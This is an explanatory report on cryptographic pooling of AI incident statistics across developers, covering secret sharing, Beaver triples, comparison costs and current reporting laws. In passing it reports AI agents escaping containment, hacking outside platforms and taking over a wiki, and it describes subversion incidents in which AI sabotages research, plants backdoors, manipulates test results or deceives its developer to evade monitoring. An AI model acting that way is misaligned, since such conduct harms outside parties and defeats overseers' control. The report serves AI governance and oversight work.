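# Secure Multiparty Computation, Differential Privacy and Trusted Enclaves for Cross-Developer AI Risk Statistics

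## The problem of pooling AI risk data in confidence

Pooling data in confidence means computing one figure, such as a total or an average, from several organizations' records while each organization keeps its own records secret. Three methods serve this purpose. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. A trusted enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one contributor, and statisticians achieve it by adding random noise. All three could apply to records that frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, rarely show to rivals or governments, such as incident counts, near misses and test results. As of December 2026, no one appears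 to have used any of these methods to publish an AI risk figure combining data from several developers.

A regulator might reasonably ask how many serious incidents all frontier developers had this quarter. The question has become more pressing since California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) cites models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and expects such incidents to become more frequent. The law is meant to generate evidence about such risks, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But Ziosi writes that California has yet to secure adequate reporting of serious incidents to the government.

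### Six developers and one total

Suppose there are six developers, A to F, and each has counted its own serious incidents for the quarter.

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 17 |

The regulator wants the total, 17, but no firm wants its own count known. That includes B, whose count of zero could mean that it had no incidents that quarter or that it did not look hard for them.

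Developers are reluctant to share partly because of trade secrets. An incident report describes what a model managed to do and how its developer caught it, and a competitor could use both. According to CalMatters (2025), companies commonly avoid sharing information about their models by redacting material they characterize as trade secrets. A count alone reveals far less than a report, but a rival might still guess from C's count of 7 how heavily C tests its models or how widely it runs them.

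Reputational risk also discourages disclosure, and it does so unfairly. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not, so C may have the best monitoring of the six and the worst headline. Withholding incidents is also risky. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The company also said that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what its developers intend. Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*,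 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. OpenAI chose those six under its own criteria, so nobody can add them to another developer's figure.

Legal liability is another obstacle, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use a written admission of seven serious incidents. California's statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, addresses part of this problem. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials who transmit them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The exemption keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining a report by request, but a court can still order a developer to hand over its own files.

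Competition law is the obstacle that developers raise most often in public. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms in restraint of trade, and exchanging sensitive information can help rivals collude even without a formal agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives future prices, product strategies and customer data as examples of sensitive information, and warns that safety work could also reveal such information, such as projected release dates. Felstead nonetheless thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. If someone did sue, a court would probably apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition, and would probably uphold the arrangement. A developer under commercial pressure may still decide that the legal,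 financial and reputational harm from an investigation would outweigh anything it would gain by cooperating.

That uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls antitrust fear a central factor in the lack of cooperation on AI risks and compares it to an earlier case in cybersecurity. The two agencies issued a reassuring policy statement on cybersecurity in 2014, but firms remained nervous because private plaintiffs and state-law claims were still possible, and Congress passed an explicit exemption for sharing threat information in 2015. A bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026 would create a similar exemption for AI security risks, but companies would have to prove that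 they acted in good faith. The article was written by people who worked on a similar legislative proposal and support the bill, and it relies partly on off-the-record comments from developers' employees. It also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalry play a part, so a new exemption might change less than its supporters hope.

Pooling weakens some of these reasons more than others. A rival who receives only the total, 17, learns nothing about C's release dates, and a plaintiff cannot tell from it which firm to sue. But the total can still embarrass the industry as a whole, and each firm still worries about whoever adds up the figures.

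### The aggregator everyone trusts

The simplest way to get the total is to appoint an aggregator, a person or body that all six developers trust. Each developer sends its count over a secure channel, and the aggregator adds the six numbers, publishes the total of 17 and deletes the individual counts. This is cheap and, unlike any more sophisticated method, lets the aggregator phone C to ask whether all seven events were really serious.

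California is building something close to a confidential pool of AI risk data. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of the incident according to a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about these incidents. The report will not identify the models involved, according to CalMatters.

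The weakness is that the aggregator sees all six counts. An employee could leak them, or an intruder could steal them by breaking into one organization instead of six. The aggregator might also use them in a way that nobody agreed to. For example, a regulator that collected them for statistics could open an investigation into C because of the 7. If the aggregator promises to delete the counts afterward, no firm can check that it did.

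Similar difficulties arise in medicine, voting and tax audits, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general vocabulary for them. It defines structured transparency as a system that enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets everyone learn the count without learning how a neighbor voted. The paper describes aggregation as the hardest kind of information flow, because the party that combines the data also wants to learn something from it, as the regulator does here.

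The framework identifies three obstacles, and Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, added the edit problem when they carried it over to AI:

- The copy problem: once A has told someone its 3, no technical barrier stops that person from passing it on.
- The bundling problem: a fact often comes attached to other facts, as when a driver shows a whole license to prove an age, and C might have to open its incident files to prove its 7.
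- The edit problem: a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered the information before sending it, so the regulator would not notice if C struck four incidents from its list.
- The recursive oversight problem: a third party that solves the other three by inspecting everything becomes the best-informed party of all, and someone then has to watch it.

Recursive oversight undermines the trusted aggregator. An auditor hired to supervise it would have to see all six firms' counts to check the sum in the ordinary way, so the counts could leak from two places instead of one. Adding a third body to supervise the auditor would make three. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can solve this problem by letting an auditor confirm that a calculation ran correctly without seeing the underlying data, but they do not think anything will truly solve the copy problem.

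### Five guarantees

Trask and colleagues replace the single idea of privacy with five separate guarantees, which they illustrate with a letter. The envelope gives input privacy, leaving sensitive matters out of the letter gives output privacy, the signature gives input verification, a wax seal gives output verification, and a safe whose combination only the recipient knows represents flow governance. Each guarantee has a specific meaning for the six developers.

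Input privacy is the ability to process information without being able to read it. Whoever adds up the counts must not learn the individual counts, and the formal definition also covers intermediate values. This matters because someone who saw the running total go from 3 after A and B to 10 after C would know that C's count was 7.

Output privacy means that a reader of the published total, 17, should not be able to work out any one firm's number. Even perfect secrecy during the calculation does not ensure this, because the total itself can reveal a firm's count. If A, B, D, E and F share their counts, which add up to 10, they can subtract 10 from 17 to get C's count of 7.

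Input verification checks where an input came from, and sometimes whether it has a particular property. With a digital signature, C can prove that the 7 is its own submission, and with more elaborate cryptographic proofs a firm could show that its incidents fell within the right dates. Neither establishes that 7 is the right number. Bluemke and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that groups could pool information about model safety and accidents anonymously, with proof that each report came from, say, a verified employee of a given institution. They had in mind the confusion over Microsoft's Bing Chat, when many unverified screenshots of its behavior spread on Twitter and some turned out to be doctored. Even with such proof, a report could be false, because a verified employee can be mistaken or lie.

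Output verification lets the firms and the regulator confirm that the announced total is the sum of the six submissions, ideally without anyone seeing them. They need it because each developer knows only its own count. If the aggregator announced 12, no developer could prove the figure wrong, and even C could be sure of an error only if the total were below 7.

Flow governance covers who may change the arrangement. The six agreed to one total per quarter. If the operator could run a second total without F, it would come to 15, and subtracting that from the agreed total would reveal F's figure of 2. Each calculation would look harmless on its own. Requiring several parties to consent to any new calculation guards against this.

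These guarantees can conflict. The better a system hides C's count, the harder it is for anyone to challenge that count, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that privacy is in tension with verification. The framework also does not settle which flow of information is the right one. Publishing only the total suits the developers, but a regulator could fairly object that what it most needs to know is that one firm accounts for 7 of the 17 incidents. Trask and colleagues sum up this difficulty as "ideal for whom" and leave the answer to whoever designs the system.

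None of the three methods supplies all five guarantees. MPC provides input privacy by replacing the aggregator with a protocol that the firms, or servers they choose, run together. It also contributes to flow governance, because no calculation can proceed unless enough of them take part. An enclave provides input privacy through hardware and helps with output verification through attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it is running. Neither prevents the subtraction that exposes C, because both output the exact total of 17. Differential privacy addresses that by adding noise to the published figure, but on its own it leaves someone holding the six true counts, so designers often combine it with one of the other two. Bluemke and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. OpenMined, an organization with which several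 of them were affiliated, has since run trials of such tools with governments and AI developers. No combination of the three ensures that the inputs are true. If C enters 1 instead of 7, MPC and the enclave will both compute 11, and differential privacy will add noise to that 11.

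## Proposed industry-wide AI risk figures and how they are collected now

Few people have proposed specific pooled figures for AI risk. In the most detailed proposal, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) set out 14 measurements of how far AI systems have taken over the work of developing AI, and of the effects. They worry that automated research could advance AI's dangerous abilities faster than its safeguards, and that AI could produce research faster than people can check it. They want companies to track most of the measurements internally. For four of them, they also recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide aggregates.

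### Four candidate figures

The ratings in this table are Chan and colleagues' own.

| Figure | What each developer would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff survey answers about each major decision | Low to moderate | High |
| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine the developer's research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
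| Distribution of compute | Computing operations spent on each activity | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, a developer would first list the decisions that count, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. Staff would then fill in a short survey for each decision, perhaps as part of the sign-off. They would report whether an AI system proposed the options, analyzed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and how closely anyone supervised the system. One possible pooled figure is the share of major decisions in which people adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes. The answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have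 reputational reasons to understate AI's role.

Subversion incidents are closest to the counts in the six-developer example. An AI system might sabotage an experiment, insert a backdoor into production code or manipulate test results. For each attempt, the developer would record what the system tried to do, when and in what setting, how staff caught it, how severe it was, and whether it looked goal-directed or more like a misunderstood instruction. The summary figure would give the number of incidents and their severity. Chan and colleagues expect this figure to be too low, perhaps by a lot, because a system that subverts research may also try to avoid detection.

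The compute figure would show how a developer divides its computing among activities from pretraining to serving customers. The key category is internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own work. If it grows relative to the computing that serves customers, AI may be doing more of the research. Companies already track their computing closely, so the main work would be labeling it consistently, and software could do much of that. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pretraining, which suggests they guard these numbers closely.

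Capital share is the simplest of the four figures. It is the percentage of a developer's R&D spending that goes to compute. The percentage should rise as machines take over work that salaried researchers used to do, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or the developer trains a larger model. Developers already keep the necessary accounts for budgets and taxes.

Chan and colleagues do not propose cryptography, so a government could follow their advice by having an official add up six confidential submissions in a spreadsheet. They warn that totals could mislead if companies measure different things under the same name.

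Bluemke and colleagues' proposed anonymous pool of accident information would hold reports as well as numbers. To get developers to take part, they suggested that owners of valuable datasets could form a consortium and refuse to let a developer use their data unless it agreed to pool its accident information. The consortium would keep the data on its own systems and let developers query it only through a controlled interface, since a developer that already had a copy would have little reason to keep sharing. This would work only as long as developers wanted the data more than they feared the disclosure.

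### Which figures are easy to compute in secret

In the most common form of MPC, the computers holding pieces of the secret inputs can add those inputs without exchanging messages, but they must communicate repeatedly to compare or divide hidden numbers, which is slower. With six developers and one calculation a quarter, even the slower operations are fast enough. The harder problems are usually limiting what the result reveals and making sure the developers' records match.

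| Type of figure | Question for developers A to F | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total | How many serious incidents were there? (17) | Easy |
| Yes/no count | How many developers had at least one? (5) | Easy |
| Histogram | How many had 0, 1–3, 4–6, and 7 or more? (1, 3, 1, 1) | Easy to compute, but revealing |
| Ratio | What share of R&D spending went on compute? | Moderate |
| Maximum | What was the highest count? (7) | Harder to compute, and revealing |
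| Overlap | How many attackers targeted at least two developers? | Hardest |

A total needs only addition, and a breakdown by severity is several totals. For a yes/no count, each developer enters 1 or 0 and the protocol adds them up. This would suit another of Chan and colleagues' measurements, a list of what each developer lets AI systems do without human approval. A regulator could ask how many of the six developers allow AI to change production code without review. But even a single count can reveal individual developers' answers. When five of the six report at least one incident, B, the only one with none, learns that all its rivals had some.

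A histogram works the same way, with each developer entering a 1 in its own range and a 0 in the others. It takes little computation, but with six firms, many ranges contain only one developer, as three of the four do here.

An industry-wide ratio can be either the average of the firms' ratios or the ratio of their combined totals. Suppose developer A spends $8 billion of its $10 billion R&D budget on compute, and developer B spends $1 billion of $2 billion. Their capital shares are 80% and 50%, which average 65%, but together they spend $9 billion of $12 billion, or 75%. The average is easier to compute secretly, because each firm can do its own division and the protocol only has to add. The 75% figure better describes where the industry's money goes. To get it, the protocol must either publish both totals, which would reveal the industry's R&D spending, or do the division in secret.

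None of the four candidate figures for governments in Chan and colleagues' paper is a maximum, but a regulator could well want one, such as the severity of the worst incident at any developer. The protocol has to compare hidden numbers to find a maximum, and the result is one firm's exact figure. If developer C had the highest incident count, 7, publishing that maximum would reveal C's count without C's name, and its rivals might guess whose it was. The regulator could instead ask a yes/no question, such as whether any developer had more than five incidents.

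Overlaps are the hardest because the inputs are lists. Suppose A and C each keep a list of internet addresses that have attacked their systems, and they want to know how many appear on both. Hashing each address with a standard one-way function and comparing the results would not protect the lists. IPv4 addresses, which are still common, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so either firm could hash all of them and look up the other's entries. Protocols for private set intersection avoid this weakness and work well when entries match exactly, but they are much less useful when A's and C's analysts describe the same attacker differently. The size of the overlap may also be of limited use on its own, since a security team would want to know which attackers the firms share.

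### Collection under contract and law

Current arrangements use contracts and law to limit what the body or firms that receive developers' data may do with it, but they do not hide the data from those recipients.

| Arrangement | What it gathers | Who sees the raw data | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Participating developers | General progress reports |
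| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, and officials to whom the state forwards reports | A yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No total required |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first phase, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), about attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information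 only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving defenses.

The agreement has led firms to share information, but the Frontier Model Forum has not released any pooled figures. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their systems. The Forum planned to extend sharing to other frontier developers. The update does not state how many vulnerabilities the firms exchanged or how often different firms found the same one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem is growing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses developers' safety practices, had earlier called the details of how the agreement works unclear. The Forum has since named the participants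 and the permitted uses.

The Forum also argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels and that mandatory reporting should cover clearly defined incidents. It reasons that broad definitions would overwhelm officials with reports, while vague ones would make the data hard to compare because each company would interpret them differently. The Forum's members have an interest in this position, since they would bear the burden of broader reporting. The point about comparability still holds, and it applies equally to any pooled count.

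California instead requires reports by law. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Each report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

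Each year, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized report that combines the incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The report will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute's definitions do not include "anonymized" or a minimum number of developers that a figure must cover before the office can publish it. A summary of a single well-known incident could identify the company even without naming it.

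The state's count may also be very small, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
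- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but the state said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. By November 2026, officials were citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that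 include expanding incident reporting. Until the law changes, the yearly summary could show few or no incidents in a year when many occurred.

The European Union's rules require more detailed incident reports than California's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it should meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory must report a serious incident to authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with a timeline, the harm done, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. Signatories must also look for incidents in news coverage, research and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to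 report them. The requirements in the summary do not include a published industry total.

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the New York and Illinois laws also cover incident reporting. One developer may therefore have to report to several governments, and a national total would have to count each incident only once.

### Whether to trust the body that collects the data

There is a strong case for simply trusting a government office with reports of serious incidents. The office can question a developer, apply one definition to every report and recognize when two reports describe the same event. In an emergency it needs to know which company is involved, so a total that hides this would be useless. Ziosi describes the idea behind California's law as "trust but verify", meaning that developers manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their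 claims. Officials could hardly check them without seeing any company's data. Once an office holds the reports, it can easily add them up, and MPC would protect little that it does not already know. The Forum's members even exchange jailbreaks under a contract, and a leaked jailbreak could do more immediate harm than a leaked incident count.

But these bodies receive only what the law compels or what companies have agreed to share, which mostly excludes near misses, most subversion attempts and the split of spending between machines and people. Developers can refuse to provide these figures, so the risk of sharing them matters. The Forum itself warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing information can trigger regulatory reporting duties. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern, that companies might understate how much of their research is done by AI for fear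 of government intervention. A developer has less reason to understate if nobody can see its answer. It still has some reason, since an alarming industry total could bring new rules for all six firms, and a regulator that sees only the total cannot notice a suspicious answer. Whether secrecy would make developers' answers more honest overall is unknown, because nobody has compared the two approaches with AI developers.

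Even a trustworthy office is hard to check from outside, because developers may not be able to see all the reports behind its total. The public may not be able to either, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. The office also depends on what developers tell it, and state laws do not specify how a company must investigate an incident or what evidence it must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

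People also move between these institutions. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. This is not improper, and regulators need people who understand the industry. But someone who has read six firms' confidential figures still knows them after changing jobs, and a confidentiality agreement only deters that person from repeating them.

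A trusted body is hardest to arrange for a figure that covers several countries. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules require developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to report certain unlawful content and user misuse to Chinese authorities. American and European developers answer to their own governments. It is hard to name an office that all of them would give their incident counts to. With MPC they would not need one, because each side could run one of the computers and neither could read the inputs alone. They would still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

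## Adding up secret inputs with multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation replaces the trusted aggregator with several computers, each of which holds a random-looking fragment of every firm's number. The computers can add the fragments to get the total of 17, although none of them holds C's 7. The parties that supply the inputs usually leave the computation to a smaller group of servers. In this example, six developers supply the inputs and three servers do the arithmetic.

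### One total from three servers

The simplest technique, additive secret sharing, uses only addition modulo 1,000, which means keeping the last three digits of any sum. To submit its count of 3, developer A draws two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 412 and 950, and calculates the third number that brings the sum to 3. That number is 641, because 412 + 950 + 641 = 2,003. A sends these three "shares" of its count over encrypted connections, with 412 going to server 1, 950 to server 2 and 641 to server 3. The other five developers do the same with their own random numbers.

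| Developer | Secret count | Server 1 receives | Server 2 receives | Server 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 412 | 950 | 641 |
| B | 0 | 275 | 118 | 607 |
| C | 7 | 836 | 294 | 877 |
| D | 1 | 59 | 733 | 209 |
| E | 4 | 580 | 367 | 57 |
| F | 2 | 901 | 426 | 675 |
| Sum, last three digits | 17 | 63 | 888 | 66 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals come to 63 + 888 + 66 = 1,017, and the last three digits are 017, or 17. This works because adding down the columns and then across gives the same result as adding across the rows and then down.

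Server 1 learns nothing from A's 412, since A drew that number without regard to its count. Servers 1 and 2 learn nothing even by combining their shares of A's count. Those shares add up to 362, so the count is 362 plus whatever server 3 holds. A had no incidents if server 3 holds 638, 3 if it holds 641, and 7 if it holds 645. Every count from 0 to 999 matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely, so faster computers would not help the two servers. The subtotals are also safe to announce, because they are random-looking shares of 17.

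The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or 1,017 incidents would look like 17. Real systems leave plenty of room. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-server design from OpenMined that works modulo 2^64, a 20-digit number.

However, additive sharing needs all three subtotals, so one crashed server stops the calculation. A half-finished submission is worse because it produces a wrong answer that looks correct. If F's connection failed before its third share arrived, server 3 would announce 391 instead of 66, and the total would be 342. To prevent this, the servers must agree on which developers' shares they all hold before adding them.

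### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir's 1979 method still works if some of the servers fail. It hides each secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. To share its count of 3, developer A picks a random slope, say 250, which gives the line y = 3 + 250x. Servers 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 253, 503 and 753. Two points determine a line, so any two servers could work out where it crosses the axis and recover the 3. A single point reveals nothing, because for every possible count there is one line that passes through both that count and the server's point.

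The sum of several lines is also a line, so the servers can add their shares as before. Reconstruction can involve division, so the modulus has to be prime, and this example uses 1,009. If B to F choose the slopes 400, 100, 620, 35 and 512, the three subtotals are 925, 824 and 723. Servers 1 and 2 recover the total as 2 × 925 − 824 = 1,026, which is 17 modulo 1,009. Servers 2 and 3 could recover the same total if server 1 were down.

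With more servers, the developers can use curves that take more points to determine. In *SEPIA*, Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues (2009) use an odd number of servers and set the number of points so that a bare majority (two of three, three of five or five of nine) can reconstruct a secret, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

An agreement should state how many shares reveal the secret, because cryptographers use "threshold" to mean either that number or the largest number of shares that do not reveal it. Wagh and colleagues used Shamir's scheme on three servers "with a threshold of 2" and wrote that even two servers together could not reconstruct anyone's data. That is true only if reconstruction takes all three shares, since if two were enough, any two operators could combine theirs and read everything.

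### Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers

Some figures require multiplication as well as addition. If the regulator wants the total number of incidents at developers that had more than five each, the servers must multiply each developer's hidden count by a hidden 1 or 0 that marks whether it passed five. They cannot do this without communicating, because the product of two split numbers includes terms that combine one server's share with another's. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) states as a general rule that, in protocols based on secret sharing, each multiplication needs an exchange of data, and the number of rounds of messages equals the length of the longest chain of multiplications that depend on one another.

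The standard technique is the Beaver triple, after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before any real data arrives, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. None of the servers knows a, b or c. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", give the steps for multiplying two secrets x and y:

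1. The servers add their shares of x and a, and reveal only the sum, e = x + a.
2. They do the same for y and b, and reveal d = y + b.
3. Each server computes e × (its share of y) − d × (its share of a) + (its share of c).

The results of step 3 are shares of xy because (x + a)y − (y + b)a + ab = xy. For example, if x = 3, y = 7, a = 120 and b = 45, then c = 5,400. The servers reveal 123 and 52, and end up with shares of 123 × 7 − 52 × 120 + 5,400 = 21. They learn nothing about x or y from 123 and 52, because a and b are random and unknown to them. The servers must use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same a, the difference between the revealed sums would equal the difference between the secrets.

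Comparisons are even harder, because a share doesn't reveal whether the number behind it is large or small. The servers usually compare numbers by working on their binary digits. They add a random mask to the hidden number and reveal the sum. They also hold shares of each binary digit of the mask, so they can subtract it digit by digit, keeping track of what carries over, without revealing the original number. This takes at least one multiplication per digit.

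SEPIA, software by Burkhart and colleagues, makes one comparison with 24*l* + 5 multiplications in 2*l* + 10 rounds, where *l* is the length of the modulus in bits. For their 62-bit modulus, that is 1,493 multiplications in 134 rounds. An earlier method needed 17,303 multiplications but only 15 rounds. SEPIA's method is faster when thousands of comparisons run in parallel, since they can share the rounds. For a single comparison between servers far apart, the older method might well be faster. If each round took a tenth of a second, waiting alone would take about 13 seconds with SEPIA's method and 1.5 seconds with the older one.

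Burkhart and colleagues also describe a shortcut for small counts. To test whether a developer had fewer than five incidents, the servers multiply its count n by n − 1, n − 2, n − 3 and n − 4. The product is zero exactly when the count is between 0 and 4. For A it is 3 × 2 × 1 × 0 × (−1) = 0, and for C it is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520. Revealing 2,520 would give away C's count, so before revealing a result the servers raise the product to a power that turns every nonzero value into 1.

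The servers use comparisons to compute the other figures. To count the developers above a threshold, they make six comparisons, one per developer, and add up the hidden 1s and 0s. To find the maximum, they compare two counts, use a multiplication to keep the larger one without learning which it was, and repeat with the next developer, which takes five comparisons for six developers.

### Encrypting the inputs instead of splitting them

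Threshold homomorphic encryption computes the same total by splitting a key instead of the data. "Homomorphic" means a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In some schemes, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 7 gives an encrypted 10. "Threshold" means several parties each hold a piece of the decryption key, and a set number of them must work together to decrypt anything.

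For the six developers, the key holders would first create a joint public key. Each developer would encrypt its count with that key and post the result. Any computer, trusted or not, could combine the six encrypted counts into one encrypted total. Each key holder would then apply its piece of the key to that total, and combining their results would give 17.

A developer needs to send only one message, and the key holders have little to do until the end. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Google built to collect statistics from Android phones. Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited their use. In the new one, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones hold the information that unlocks the total, with random noise added. Six companies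 with permanent servers would gain less from the single-message design than millions of phones do. MIT's SCRAM platform also computed on encrypted inputs. MIT News described it as a way to measure companies' security risk without making them disclose their data.

The method still requires trust in the key holders, because enough of them could collude to decrypt C's submission instead of the total. The encryption also depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so someone who stored the six encrypted counts could read them if a later attack broke the scheme. A single additive share, by contrast, would never reveal a count. Multiplying and comparing encrypted data also tends to be slow, so several designers of statistics like these have preferred secret sharing.

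### How long it takes

To compute a sum, each of the six developers sends three numbers and each server announces one. Computing time is negligible. In a trial by Wagh and colleagues, 1,000 simulated participants each split a yearly average sleep score among three servers, and the network returned the overall average in about 59 seconds.

For comparisons, the delay between the servers matters most. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, timed 10,000 comparisons of 32-bit numbers with their own protocol and with Rabbit, a leading earlier one. They ran both on a single machine that simulated a fast local network and a long-distance connection with a delay of a tenth of a second.

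| Network | Servers assumed to | Rabbit | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Follow the protocol | 0.75 s | 0.27 s |
| Long-distance | Follow the protocol | 13.3 s | 6.1 s |
| Local | Possibly cheat | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Long-distance | Possibly cheat | 27.3 s | 11.4 s |

Wang and colleagues gained much of this speed by trusting an extra party, a "dealer", to prepare the random material in advance. The dealer never sees the inputs, but it must not collude with any server.

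Published times can also leave out preparation, which is often the slow part. Wang and colleagues note that preparing for Rabbit's comparisons can take dozens of times as much work as the comparisons themselves. A second survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), measured functions such as square roots and logarithms under MASCOT, a protocol for two parties who may both cheat. Preparation took about 1,000 times as much communication as the calculation itself and, on a local network, about 1,000 times as long. *CryptDough* (2026) presents a new analysis system up to 4.7 times faster than the widely used MP-SPDZ software, but for protocols in which most parties may cheat, it reports only the time after preparation.

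De Viti and colleagues compared 25 protocols in MP-SPDZ, mostly with three computers on a fast network, and found that none was best overall. Among those that assume every server follows the protocol, Yao's garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a whole calculation and another runs it, was the fastest for 1,024 comparisons. But garbled circuits send a lot of data, and on a slow enough connection a protocol that also guards against cheating was faster. Every protocol they tested needed more resources as the number of computers increased. They advise using the smallest group of servers that meets the security requirement, and note that the most mature software is built for two or three.

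This overhead matters to hospitals that want to analyze millions of records together, but AI developers processing six numbers once a quarter could choose their protocol for its security and ignore its speed.

### Servers that cheat or quit

Every MPC protocol makes assumptions about how the servers behave and how many of them may be corrupt. An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious server may do anything, including sending false numbers. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the servers are corrupt. Protocols for a dishonest majority usually stay secure even if all but one server is corrupt, but they tend to be more complex and send more data.

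The three-server sum assumes honest-but-curious servers. If server 2 announced 893 instead of 888, the published total would be 22 instead of 17. Server 2 would know the true total, and no one else could detect the error.

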